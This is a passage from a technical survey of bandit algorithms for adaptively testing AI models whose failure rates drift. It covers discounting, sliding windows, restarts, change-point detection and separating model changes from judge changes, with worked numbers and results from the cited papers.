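If the evaluator discounts a scenario's results only when testing that scenario, the scenarios no longer share one memory, and each can keep 20 results of its own. Dynamic Thompson sampling, a 2011 method that Raj and Kalyani compare with their own, does this once an arm's counts reach a set limit. This approach suits changes that testing itself causes, such as patches after reported failures. However, it never discounts the old results of a scenario that goes untested. If A still fails 80% of the time after a release but B now fails every time, A's results give the algorithm no reason to return to B. Raj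 and Kalyani give a case of this kind as a reason to discount every arm.

Discounting by model version shrinks all the counts, but only when a new version arrives. Keeping a tenth of A's record leaves 8 failures and 2 passes, and the mean reaches 0.3 after 27 trials. It takes the same number with $\gamma=0.95$, but here every result from the new version keeps its full weight, however many scenarios there are. This makes discounting by version the best of the three methods for announced updates, but it doesn't adjust for unannounced ones.

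### Choosing the length of the memory

A short memory makes estimates noisy, and a long one makes them stale. Suppose an evaluator repeatedly tests one scenario whose failure rate is near 50% and rises by $d$ per trial. The average of the last $w$ results has a random error of about $\sqrt{0.25/w}$ and lags behind the current rate by about $dw/2$. The combined error, in percentage points, is:

| Window | Fast drift (0.2 points per trial) | Slow drift (0.025 points per trial) |
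|---|---|---|
| 10 trials | 16 | 16 |
| 50 trials | 9 | 7 |
| 200 trials | 20 | 4 |

The squared error is smallest with a window of $w=(0.5/d^2)^{1/3}$, which is 50 trials for the fast drift and 200 for the slow one. If the scenario is one of 50 tested in rotation, the fast drift moves its rate by 10 points between its trials. Even the best window then contains fewer than four of its results and gives an inaccurate estimate.

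The regret bound for sliding-window Thompson sampling contains a similar trade-off. With $N$ sudden changes in $T$ trials, Fiandri and colleagues prove that the expected number of times the algorithm wrongly chooses a given arm is at most of order

$$N\tau+\frac{T\ln\tau}{\Delta^2\tau},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other while the window contains no change. The first term covers the $\tau$ trials after each change, when the window mixes old and new results. The second covers relearning, since the algorithm forgets each weak arm about $T/\tau$ times and needs on the order of $\ln\tau/\Delta^2$ trials to rule it out again. Setting $\tau$ in proportion to $\sqrt{T\ln T/N}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{NT\ln T}/\Delta^2$. The proof also corrects errors in a 2020 analysis of the same algorithm.

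For gradual drift, the guarantee holds only if the window is too short for the ranking to reverse within it. If each scenario's rate can move by up to 0.2 points per trial, two scenarios that differ by 20 points could become equal in 50 trials, so telling them apart requires a window shorter than that.

Discounting has a comparable guarantee when it uses normal distributions. In *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023) prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{TN}$ for this version, ignoring logarithmic factors. Raj and Kalyani prove no regret bound for the Beta version. The constant in the normal version's bound includes $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, so the bound is too loose to estimate losses in a real evaluation.

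These theorems are also of little use for choosing the memory length. For 1,000 trials and one update, the discount that Qi and colleagues recommend corresponds to a memory of about 22 trials, while the window formula that Fiandri and colleagues use in their experiments, $4\sqrt{T\ln T}$, gives 332. Both lead to nearly the same growth in regret as $T$ increases, because the theorems don't specify the constant multiplier.

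Those experiments used ten arms and 50,000 trials, with three sudden changes in the best arm. Ordinary Thompson sampling did best before the first change, but the Beta version of sliding-window Thompson sampling took the lead soon afterwards and kept it. The Beta version did best with the recommended window of about 2,900 trials. With the shortest window, about nine trials for ten arms, it explored too much and had higher regret.

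### Restarting on a schedule

Another option is to discard all past results at fixed intervals. Besbes and colleagues' Rexp3 algorithm divides the evaluation into blocks of $H$ trials. Within each block it runs Exp3, which picks arms at random but favours those with higher rewards so far. At the end of the block, Rexp3 resets every arm to an equal chance.

The best block length $H$ balances the regret from relearning in every block against the regret from changes within blocks. Relearning adds up to order $T\sqrt{K/H}$ in total, and changes add up to order $HV$, where $V$ is the variation budget. Setting the two equal gives $H=K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$. This is the same block length as in the lower-bound argument, and the resulting regret nearly matches that bound. With 50 scenarios and 1,000 trials, the evaluator should restart every 126 trials if $V=5$, but only every 679 if they expect a single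 update of 0.4. The guarantee holds for any pattern of change within the variation budget, but the evaluator must know $V$ to set the schedule.

Rexp3 was among the worst performers in tests by Fiandri and colleagues, who attribute this to settings chosen from theory instead of tuned to the problem. An algorithm that restarts on a fixed schedule can also restart just before an update and then keep stale results through most of the next block. An evaluator who knows the release dates should restart the algorithm on those dates.

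### The cost of an unknown rate of change

An algorithm that does not know how much the failure rates will change has to keep checking arms in case they do. Zhang's variance-aware bounds separate the cost of checking from the cost of noisy outcomes. Let $Q$ be an upper limit on the sum, over all trials, of the largest outcome variance among the arms. If the evaluator knows both $Q$ and $V$, the best achievable worst-case regret is, within a logarithmic factor,

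$$\min\Big\{T,\;K+\sqrt{KQ}+(KQVT)^{1/3}+\sqrt{KT}\,\min(V,\sqrt V)\Big\}.$$

The first term inside the sum, $K$, comes from trying every arm once. The next two come from noise, and the last comes from checking for changes. For 50 scenarios, 1,000 trials, maximum noise and one update of 0.4, the four terms are about 50, 112, 171 and 89 failures, ignoring constants. If every scenario gave the same verdict each time until the update, the two middle terms would be zero, but the term for checking would remain.

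Zhang then proves that, even with noise-free outcomes, the regret of any algorithm without $V$ must exceed this benchmark on some sequence by a factor of at least order $(T/K)^{1/4}$. This is because an algorithm given the information that nothing will change can try each arm once and stop exploring, while one without that information is subject to the trade-off described earlier. With 50 scenarios and ignoring constants, the factor is about 2 for 1,000 trials and about 12 for a million. The proven constant is 1/128, so the theorem does not establish any penalty at the size of an ordinary evaluation.

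This does not contradict earlier results on noisy outcomes. Seznec and colleagues describe AdSwitch, an algorithm that achieves the best possible growth rate of regret without knowing the number of changes. That rate allows regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ when nothing changes, which is enough to cover regular checks. Zhang's benchmark for an unchanging, noise-free evaluation allows regret of only order $K$. How well an algorithm can do when noise is low and the budgets are unknown remains open.

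### Information that will soon expire

The methods above estimate current failure rates better, but they still explore as if everything they learn will stay useful. An evaluator who tests an unfamiliar scenario an hour before a new release learns something that may soon be worthless. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) proposes *predictive sampling*, which explores less when the information gained will soon be out of date.

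Their example is a choice between two coins, with a dollar for every head. The first is known to land heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Before each toss, there is a 99% chance that the second coin is replaced by a new one, which is again equally likely to be either type. Tossing the second coin reveals its type, but that coin will almost certainly be replaced before the next toss.

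Thompson sampling draws a value for the second coin's current probability of heads and tosses that coin if the value exceeds 0.99. The draw is 1 at least 49.5% of the time, so the algorithm tosses the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents per toss, compared with 99 cents if it always tossed the first. Discounting or a sliding window doesn't solve this, because both leave the second coin's probability of heads uncertain, so the algorithm still tends to toss it.

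Predictive sampling chooses in three steps:

1. Draw a plausible sequence of future outcomes for every arm.
2. Calculate each arm's expected outcome now, as if that future were certain to happen.
3. Choose the arm with the highest expected outcome.

If an arm is stable, its future outcomes reveal its present rate, so the estimate in step 2 varies widely between imagined futures, and the algorithm sometimes picks that arm. If the arm changes quickly, its future outcomes reveal little about its present rate, and the estimate stays close to the average. The second coin's estimate always lies between 0.245 and 0.755, so the algorithm always tosses the first coin and earns 99 cents. When nothing changes, predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

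Liu and colleagues also give a formula for normally distributed outcomes whose averages drift around a fixed level. If the long-run variance of an arm's average and the variance of the noise are both 1, and successive averages have a correlation of 0.9, the draws for an untried arm have 56% of their variance under Thompson sampling. This falls to 0.5% at a correlation of 0.1, so the algorithm hardly explores that arm.

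In simulations with two arms, predictive sampling earned more reward than Thompson sampling at every combination of drift speeds tested. In two further settings, it also beat discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB, Rexp3 and a version of Thompson sampling that did not account for change. The comparison favoured predictive sampling because the researchers gave it the equations and settings that governed the drift, apart from a cap on the rewards. They gave the other algorithms only the number of changes or the variation budget. They also left out discounted and sliding-window Thompson sampling.

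The guarantees are most useful when change is very fast. In a two-coin example where the first coin lands heads 90% of the time, the bounds show that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling only if the chance of replacing the second coin exceeds 85% per toss. The paper also describes a case where predictive sampling ignores how soon information expires, because outcomes are noise-free and each arm's rate resets at regular intervals. Most model updates are many trials apart, so an evaluator would probably gain little from predictive sampling except shortly before a scheduled release or on scenarios that depend on unstable websites.

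### Carrying evidence into a new version

Old results can still help after an update if they enter the new evaluation as a weakened prior. The right weight depends on how much updates usually change a failure rate. Suppose a scenario had $n$ trials under the old version at failure rate $p$, and updates shift such rates by a typical amount $s$ (the standard deviation of the shift). As evidence about the new version, the old average has variance $p(1-p)/n+s^2$, so it is worth

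$$n'=\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)/n+s^2}$$

new trials. For scenario A, with 100 trials and a failure rate of 80%, this is 80 trials if $s$ is 2 percentage points and 14 if it is 10. In the second case, the old record can never be worth more than 16 new trials, even if it contains thousands of results. The evaluator should therefore limit the weight a prior may have instead of always keeping a fixed share of the old counts.

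Updates often leave most scenarios unchanged and change a few completely. A mixture prior handles this better than any single weight. For A, the evaluator might give 90% probability to the old distribution, Beta(81, 21), and 10% to a flat one. If A then passes five times in a row, the probability of the flat distribution rises from 10% to 97%, because five passes would be very unlikely at the old failure rate. If A keeps failing as before, the old record keeps most of its influence.

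The prior can also come from other models. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) uses the recorded scores of older models to estimate a new model's score on a whole benchmark. It groups questions on which the older models had identical scores and uses the average of those scores as the initial prediction for each group. Groups with similar scores have correlated predictions, so a surprising answer in one also changes the estimates for the others. The method picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, and stops when the overall estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrow enough.

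Across seven benchmarks, the method had the lowest error in nearly all cases, including a hard test in which the new models were the ten best available and the researchers built the prior only from much weaker ones. The gains grew with the number of older models. With few older models and pass-or-fail scores, many questions end up in the same group, and the new model's results may differ across them even though the older models' results did not. The method then chooses questions at random.

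*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) also uses older models' records to predict a new model's answers, but its confidence intervals remain valid however bad the predictions are. Bad predictions make the intervals shrink more slowly, so the evaluator needs more trials. In simulations, this happened when the new model differed substantially from the older ones. No method of choosing questions was always best, and uniform sampling was often competitive. BayesAME's intervals are not guaranteed to remain valid when predictions are bad, so its stopping rule could end an evaluation too early if the new model fails in an unfamiliar way.

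A misleading prior is more dangerous in a search for failures. Suppose older models almost never failed a refund scenario, so the evaluator gives its failure rate a prior of Beta(1, 19), but a new version fails it every time. If another scenario's distribution is Beta(17, 5), Thompson sampling will practically never choose the refund scenario, so it will not discover the problem. With a flat prior, it would choose the refund scenario 23% of the time. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's policy limits this risk by giving its predictions the weight of only two trials.

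### Failure rates that only fall

After a patch, an evaluator may reasonably assume that failure rates will fall or stay the same. Seznec and colleagues call such arms *rotting* and designed an algorithm, RAW-UCB, that needs no preset window for them. If scenario $i$ has had $n_i$ trials by trial $t$, and $\hat p_i^{\,h}$ is its failure rate over the last $h$ of them, its score for pass-or-fail outcomes is

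$$\min_{1\le h\le n_i}\left(\hat p_i^{\,h}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{h}}\right),$$

with the exploration setting that their proof requires. This is the UCB1 score calculated over every possible window, and the algorithm keeps the lowest. When rates can only fall, an average of past results can be too high because it is stale but never too low for that reason. Each window therefore gives a valid upper limit on the current rate, and the lowest is the most informative.

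For example, suppose one scenario has failed all 50 of its trials before a patch fixes it completely, and another has failed 12 of 30 trials, with the failures spread evenly. UCB1 runs the repaired scenario 31 more times before switching to the other one, while RAW-UCB switches after 11 more runs.

When failure rates fall only with time, RAW-UCB achieves regret of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, without needing to know $V$ or $T$. It also has a near-optimal guarantee when rates fall only because of the evaluator's own trials. It doesn't have to recheck neglected scenarios for higher failure rates, because the rates can't have risen. No algorithm can offer such a guarantee when both kinds of decline occur together, for the reason given earlier.

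An update that introduces a new fault breaks RAW-UCB's assumption that failure rates never rise. RAW-UCB never gives a scenario a higher score than UCB1 would for the same results, so a run of old passes can keep the score low after the scenario starts failing again. An evaluator could use RAW-UCB to follow patches within one version, but should discard the old results when a release might have made the model fail some scenarios more often.

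## Detecting a change and starting again

Forgetting old results makes every estimate less precise, even when nothing has changed. An evaluator can instead keep all the results, test them for signs of a change, and discard them only when the test fires. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, describe how to build such a method from almost any ordinary bandit algorithm and a suitable test:

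1. Try every scenario once, in a fixed order.
2. Let the bandit algorithm choose the next trials.
3. After each trial, including those in step 1, test that scenario's results for a change.
4. If the test fires, discard the results of all scenarios and return to step 1.
5. If it has not fired after a set number of trials, return to step 1 and keep the results.

Without the regular checks in step 1, a scenario that the bandit algorithm neglects could never set off the test.

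### The likelihood ratio test

Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, use a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test. It compares two explanations of a scenario's results: one failure rate throughout, or one rate up to some trial and a different rate after it. For a scenario with $n$ results, the statistic is

$$G_n=\max_{1\le s<n}\Big[s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p_{1:s},\hat p_{1:n})+(n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p_{s+1:n},\hat p_{1:n})\Big],$$

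where $\hat p_{a:b}$ is the observed failure rate from trial $a$ to trial $b$. The function

$$\mathrm{kl}(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how strongly each trial counts, on average, against a failure rate of $p$ when the rate is really $q$, and it is zero when the two are equal. Because the test tries every possible split, the evaluator doesn't need to know when the change happened or how large it was.

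The test fires when $G_n$ reaches $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the intended probability of a false alarm. In the earlier example, scenario A failed 80 of 100 trials before a release cut its failure rate to 10%. Suppose it fails one of the next 12 trials. Splitting the results at the release gives 12.6, which exceeds the threshold of 11.7 for $\delta=0.01$, so the test has fired by then.

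Besson and colleagues recommend that threshold in practice because the one in their proof looked too cautious in simulations. They prove that the chance of a false alarm stays below $\delta$, however long the test runs, but they prove this only for a much higher threshold (about 42 in this example), which would take nearly 70 trials of A to reach.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of scenarios. If each of 50 independent tests has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will occur and cause the evaluator to discard good results. Setting $\delta$ to 0.02% per scenario keeps the overall chance near 1%, but the alarm for A then comes after about 17 trials instead of 12.

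Detection also depends on how many trials a scenario had *before* the change. Scenario B had failed once in 20 trials when the release raised its failure rate to 60%. That is a huge change, but if the results follow their averages, the test needs about 84 more trials of B to detect it. With only 20 earlier results, the old failure rate is too uncertain for the evidence to build up quickly. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, give a bound that shows this dependence. With $m$ trials before a change of size $\Delta$, and equal limits on false and late alarms, their bound $d$ on the delay satisfies

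$$\frac1d=\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2\beta}-\frac1m,$$

ignoring rounding, where $\beta$ is the test's threshold and $\sigma^2$ is at most $\tfrac14$ for pass-or-fail results. If $m$ is too small, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the theorem gives no guarantee at all. Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of trials needed on both sides of it.

### Why small regressions are hard to detect

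Detecting a change takes roughly $\ln(1/\text{error})/\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$ trials, where $p$ is the old failure rate and $q$ is the new one. Each trial after the change adds $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$ to the evidence on average, and an error rate of 1% requires total evidence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. This estimate is low because it assumes that the evaluator already knows both failure rates.

| Change in failure rate | Trials of the affected scenario | Trials if all 50 scenarios need that many |
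|---|---|---|
| 80% to 10% | 4 | 200 |
| 50% to 10% | 13 | 630 |
| 10% to 30% | 30 | 1,500 |
| 5% to 10% | 223 | 11,000 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,177 | 59,000 |

A patch that fixes a bad scenario is therefore easy to detect, while an update that doubles a rare failure is very hard to detect. This is a problem for safety testing, where a rare failure may matter most. The GLR test makes the problem worse because it has to estimate both rates. To detect the rise from 5% to 10%, it needs about 1,850 trials before the change and as many after it.

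The bandit algorithm adds to this imbalance. When it is searching for failures, it keeps testing the scenarios that fail most, so it soon collects enough results to detect a repair. A scenario that used to pass gets few trials beyond the regular checks, so a new fault there can go undetected for much longer.

If an update affects every scenario, the evaluator can pool the regular checks, which are split equally among scenarios. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in all 50 scenarios then takes about 223 checks in total, rather than 223 per scenario. The checks chosen by the bandit algorithm don't belong in this pool, because the average would also move whenever the algorithm switched scenarios. Pooling can't help if only one scenario gets worse, because a rise of 5 percentage points in one scenario moves the average by just 0.1 points.

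### Checking 50 scenarios with 1,000 trials

With $\delta=0.01$, the GLR test needs at least 13 results to detect a change, even if a scenario passes every trial before the change and fails every trial after it. Giving all 50 scenarios 13 trials uses 650 of the 1,000 trials and is only enough to detect a complete reversal near the middle of the evaluation.

Besson and colleagues set the share of trials spent on checks to

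$$\alpha_k=\alpha_0\sqrt{\frac{kK\ln T}{T}},$$

where $K$ is the number of arms, $k-1$ is the number of restarts so far and $\alpha_0$ is a constant. Checks become more frequent after each restart because several alarms suggest that changes are common. This is how the method avoids having to know the number of changes in advance.

With 50 scenarios, 1,000 trials and $\alpha_0=1$, the initial share is 59%. One restart raises it to 83%, and after a second restart the formula gives more than 100%. If the test never raises an alarm, the schedule uses 600 trials for 12 rounds of checks. A scenario that the bandit algorithm otherwise ignores gets 12 results, one fewer than an alarm requires at $\delta=0.01$.

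Fewer checks worked better in their simulations, which used random problems with five arms, up to six changes and 20,000 trials. With $\alpha_0=1$, the method lost 611 units of reward on average, more than the 515 lost by an ordinary bandit algorithm that ignored change. With $\alpha_0=0.1$, the loss fell to 252. For 50 scenarios and 1,000 trials, $\alpha_0=0.1$ gives only two rounds of checks, so the method would usually miss changes in neglected scenarios. An evaluator with this budget can therefore watch a few important scenarios closely or look for a change in the average, but cannot monitor all 50 separately.

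The theoretical guarantee does not help at this size either, because it requires changes to be at least twice an allowed detection delay apart. For 50 scenarios and 1,000 trials with $\alpha_0=1$, that delay exceeds 9,000 trials, even for a change of 70 percentage points.

### Three methods that do not need to know the rate of change

*Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm with an Unknown Number of Distribution Changes* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) introduced AdSwitch, the earliest of the three. As Besson and colleagues describe it, AdSwitch stops using arms that look poor but rechecks them at random. For each recheck, it picks a change size $\Delta$ to look for and tries the arm on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ times in a row. Ignoring constants, that is about 6 trials for a change of 40 percentage points and 400 for a change of 5. It picks small values of $\Delta$ less often, which limits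 the total number of trials used for rechecks.

MASTER (Wei and Luo, 2021) works with many bandit and reinforcement-learning algorithms. It starts copies of the chosen algorithm at random times, some for short periods and some for long ones, and always follows the copy with the shortest period. Short copies start afresh, so they may detect that a neglected arm has improved. MASTER restarts everything if a copy earns far more than the algorithm's estimates allow, or if the overall reward falls far below them.

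Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) object in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that these tests cannot fire in any realistic evaluation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test statistic can exceed 1, but with 1,000 trials the lower of the two thresholds is at least 43. They calculate that MASTER needs at least 1.24 billion trials for its detection to work, and 143 billion with Wei and Luo's own settings for two arms. By the same formulas, the more lenient test could in principle fire after about 80 million trials, still far beyond any evaluation budget.

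Their simulations agree with the calculation. With five arms and 100,000 trials, MASTER detected no changes in any setting, and it performed much like an algorithm that restarted at random. When 10 changes of moderate size occurred, the GLR method declared about eight. When the changes were small and the worst arm became the best, it declared only about one in ten.

MASTER's regret bound has the best possible growth rate without advance knowledge of the changes, which is a strong theoretical argument for it. However, Wei and Luo's paper contains no experiments, and the proof is now disputed. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report in *DARLING* that the proof conditions on an event that alters the probabilities of the random schedule, but then uses the original probabilities. They know of no way to repair this error. The objection about thresholds does not depend on the error, because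 it follows from the size of the numbers.

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, presents detection-augmented learning (DAL), a more general version of the five-step method above that covers nine types of bandit problem. DAL checks for changes in the rewards themselves, whereas MASTER checks for violations of a regret bound. On nine real datasets, including click logs, stock prices, clinical trials and processor settings, DAL had the best result or was close to it. It also did well under slow drift, but a discounting method did better under fast drift in two of three settings.

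DAL still misses many changes. In one simulation with 50,000 trials, a detector using only the regular checks caught an average of 5.1 out of 9.3 changes, with a mean delay of 1,624 trials for detected changes. Choosing checks according to where evidence of change was building up raised the average to 6.3 and cut the mean delay to 1,030 trials, but did not reduce regret over the 50,000 trials. Even the shorter delay is longer than a 1,000-trial evaluation.

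DAL's default schedule also makes very few checks. For 50 scenarios and 1,000 trials, the formula puts more than 21,000 trials between rounds of checks, so each scenario is checked once at the start and again only after a restart. In the main simulation with linear bandits, with 10 checking options and 50,000 trials, the initial gap is about 165,000 trials. DAL's good results there must have come mostly from testing the trials that the bandit algorithm chose, which the researchers allowed in their experiments. Those results are therefore not evidence that DAL would detect a new fault in a neglected scenario.

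Besson and colleagues compared several approaches on two simulated problems, each with three arms, 5,000 trials and four changes. The table gives the average reward lost.

| Method | One arm changes each time | All arms change each time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit algorithm | 270 | 162 |
| Sliding window | 186 | 182 |
| GLR test, restarting all arms | 199 | 209 |
| GLR test, restarting one arm | 200 | 206 |
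| AdSwitch, simplified | 1,339 | 1,418 |
| Restarts on the true dates of the changes | 59 | 65 |

AdSwitch did very badly, though the researchers had to simplify it because the full version takes too long to run. The GLR test did not beat the sliding window, which had the advantage of being given the number of changes. When all arms changed, ignoring the changes worked better than either method. Detection was more useful in longer runs. With 100,000 trials and all arms changing, the GLR test that restarted all arms lost 989, compared with 1,258 for the sliding window and 2,425 for the ordinary algorithm.

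The researchers who made these comparisons were all proposing or defending their own detectors. They used simulations or data from other fields, not logs from AI evaluations, so the detectors' error rates and detection delays on such logs remain unknown.

### Changes that do not require a restart

If a model fails 90% of the time in the worst scenario and its failure rate in another rises from 10% to 30%, an evaluator looking for the most failures should keep testing the first. Restarting would waste trials on relearning that the first scenario is still the worst.

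*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) gives an algorithm, ArmSwitch, whose regret depends on how often the best arm changes, not on how often any failure rate does. With $S$ such switches, $K$ arms and $T$ trials, its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{K(S+1)T}\,\log^2(KT).$$

A hundred changes that leave the same arm in front therefore do not increase the bound.

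Suk and Kpotufe go further in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021). Even a new best arm may not justify a restart if the old one is almost as good. Their algorithm drops an arm once choosing it would have lost a significant amount of reward over some stretch of trials. It retries dropped arms from time to time, and a full restart becomes necessary only when every arm has met the condition for being dropped at some point since the last restart.

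Whether an evaluator should ignore other changes depends on the aim. These methods are suitable for finding as many failures as possible, and can be suitable for choosing between models if only the current leader matters. They are unsuitable for estimating failure rates or detecting regressions. For example, a rise from 5% to 10% in unauthorised refunds would not affect which scenario fails most, but a safety team would want to know about it.

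### What to restart, and when

Restarting only the arm that set off the alarm keeps more of the old results than restarting every arm, but it had no clear advantage in Besson and colleagues' tests. The two versions performed almost equally on the problems in the table, even when only one arm changed at a time. On the random problems, where each change affected an arm with probability one half, restarting one arm lost 691 units of reward and restarting all of them lost 611. Huang and colleagues argue that partial restarts can be expected to help only if the evaluator knows something about which arms change together.

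Evaluators often know which scenarios a change affects. A redesigned booking page affects the scenarios that use it, and a patch to the refund rules affects refund scenarios. Restarting only the affected scenarios keeps useful results for the rest. A model update may affect every scenario, so one clear alarm is a good reason to restart them all. In the example with scenarios A and B, restarting both after A's alarm also removes B's misleading record, so the algorithm soon identifies B as the worse scenario. If the evaluator restarts only A, B's old passes still lower its estimated failure rate.

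When a release is announced, the evaluator already knows when to restart and doesn't need a test. In the table, knowing the release dates reduced the loss by about 70% compared with the GLR test.

To catch silent updates, an evaluator can monitor the model directly as well as test the verdicts. The one-letter requests that Chauvin and colleagues sent every hour cost little and work regardless of how often a scenario fails. If they signal a change, the evaluator can run a round of checks immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled one. The signal alone does not justify discarding results, because some changes to a service do not affect verdicts. An alarm in the verdicts is also ambiguous, because a new judge can cause one even if the model has stayed the same.

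## Telling a changed model from a changed judge

When a judge becomes stricter, uneven allocation can distort the comparison between scenarios, as described earlier. The distorted rates can then mislead the algorithm that chooses the next trials. Suppose scenario A truly fails 50% of the time and scenario B 40%, and partway through the evaluation a new judge adds 20 points to both recorded rates. Before the change, an algorithm searching for failures gives A 90 trials and B only 10. After it, B's recorded rate is 60%, and 20 such trials raise B's average to 53%, above A's. The algorithm therefore switches to B and rarely tests A under the new judge. Once each scenario has had 100 trials, the record looks like this:

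| | Old judge | New judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 90 trials, 50% failures | 10 trials, 70% failures | 52% |
| Scenario B | 10 trials, 40% failures | 90 trials, 60% failures | 58% |

B appears 6 points worse, although A is 10 points worse under either judge. Further trials of B only widen the false gap.

### Comparing arms under the same judge

If the evaluator knows when the judge changed, the simplest remedy is to compare A and B separately under each judge and average the two gaps. This gives the correct 10 points on average, but the uneven allocation leaves a standard error of about 11 points, compared with about 7 if each scenario had received 50 trials under each judge.

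A randomized trial avoids the problem by keeping each arm's probability of selection constant. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2022) adapts Thompson sampling to keep some of that protection. Its algorithm models each result as depending on both the arm and the conditions at the time, and draws a value for the arm's average across all the conditions that matter. In a simulated week-long experiment with 700 users, where results varied by day, the algorithm chose a nearly optimal arm, as round-robin did, but lost less reward along the way. Ordinary Thompson sampling did badly, and so did a version of UCB with the same correction as the new algorithm.

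Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Identifying the Best Arm in the Presence of Global Environment Shifts*, estimate the shift directly. They write the result of arm $i$ in period $j$ as

$$r_{ij}=\mu_i+s_j+\text{noise},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the arm's own quality and $s_j$ is a shift common to all arms. A regression estimates all the qualities and shifts together. With only two arms, this amounts to comparing them within each period. With more, it can also compare arms that never shared a period, provided that other arms link them. If the old judge scored A and C and the new one scored B and C, the change in C's results gives an estimate of the shift, which the evaluator can then subtract. Without C, no calculation could separate the shift from the difference between A and B.

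An allocation algorithm therefore has to create these links. Srisawad and colleagues propose LinLUCB, which alternates between the leading arm and its strongest challenger, and always tests two different arms at the start of a new period. It beat round-robin in every simulation reported, while most adaptive methods that ignored the shifts did worse than round-robin. The shifts ranged up to 20, while neighbouring arms differed by 0.5, so the simulations strongly favoured a method that corrects for shifts.

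LinLUCB also needs to know when each period begins, and it assumes that every arm shifts by the same amount. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the shifts usually differ between arms. In the earlier example of judge errors, the stricter judge added 18.5 percentage points to the safest scenario's recorded failure rate but only 6.5 to the worst scenario's.

Even a perfect estimate of the shift does not show whether the judge or the model caused it.

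### Anchors that only the judge can move

To find the cause, an evaluator can have the judge rescore old outputs. The model does not run again, so if the scores change, the scoring must have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds this check into a continuous monitor with two parts.

The main part monitors the system by testing for a fall in the strong judge's average score. A cheap judge scores every new item, and a strong judge scores a random sample to correct the cheap judge's errors. Each combination of topic and quality (such as helpfulness or correctness) is tested separately, because pooling the topics hid a mild regression in one topic at every sampling rate Li tried.

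The other part watches the strong judge. Before monitoring begins, the evaluator sets aside an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items with human labels. At regular intervals, the strong judge rescores one of these anchors, chosen at random. If it gives the anchor a score of $y_i$ and the human label is $h_i$, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

$$g_i=\frac{y_i-h_i+1}{2}.$$

Let $g_0$ be the average gap over all the anchors when monitoring began. The anchor items and their labels never change, so only a change in the scoring can move the average gap, even if the model gets better or worse.

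The monitor tests for such a change with an e-process, which works like a series of bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe the idea as betting repeatedly against a claimed average, and rejecting the claim if the bets make a lot of money. Here the claim is that the average gap is still $g_0$. To test for a stricter judge, the monitor starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each rescored anchor by

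$$e_i=1+\lambda_i\,(g_0-g_i).$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ may depend only on earlier results and is capped so that the money never becomes negative. Reversing the sign of the bracket tests for a more lenient judge. If the judge has not changed, $e_i$ averages 1, so no betting strategy can be expected to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* reaching 100 units is then at most 1%, however often the evaluator checks. With five qualities and two directions, there are ten such games, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

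If the judge's scores drop by 0.25, the average gap falls by 0.125. With $g_0=0.5$ and the largest permitted stake of 2, each anchor multiplies the money by about 1.25, so the money passes 100 units after 21 anchors. In Li's simulations of a drop this large on one dataset, the alarm went off after a median of 120 items, or 24 anchors at one every five items.

A rule combines the alarms from the two parts into one of three verdicts:

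- **None**, if neither alarm fires.
- **Judge**, if the anchor alarm fires before the main alarm or within a set number of items after it.
- **System**, if the main alarm fires and the anchors stay quiet throughout that *guard window*.

The guard window is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the scores in the main monitor, so the main alarm may fire before the anchors provide enough evidence. A longer window delays a "system" verdict, but the 10% limit on falsely blaming the judge still holds.

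### Results for two judge changes

Li tested the monitor on 1,498 assistant responses from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each test simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items from stored scores, with the change after item 300. The strong judge scored 30% of the items and rescored one of 200 anchors every five items.

In one test, a newer and slightly more lenient Gemini model replaced the strong judge. The monitor returned "judge" in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, where it missed the change in the other ten. The HelpSteer2 count apparently includes two alarms that fired before the change, because Li's comparison with other detectors, which excludes early alarms, gives 97%. The monitor never attributed the change to the system, but this was partly guaranteed because the main monitor detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

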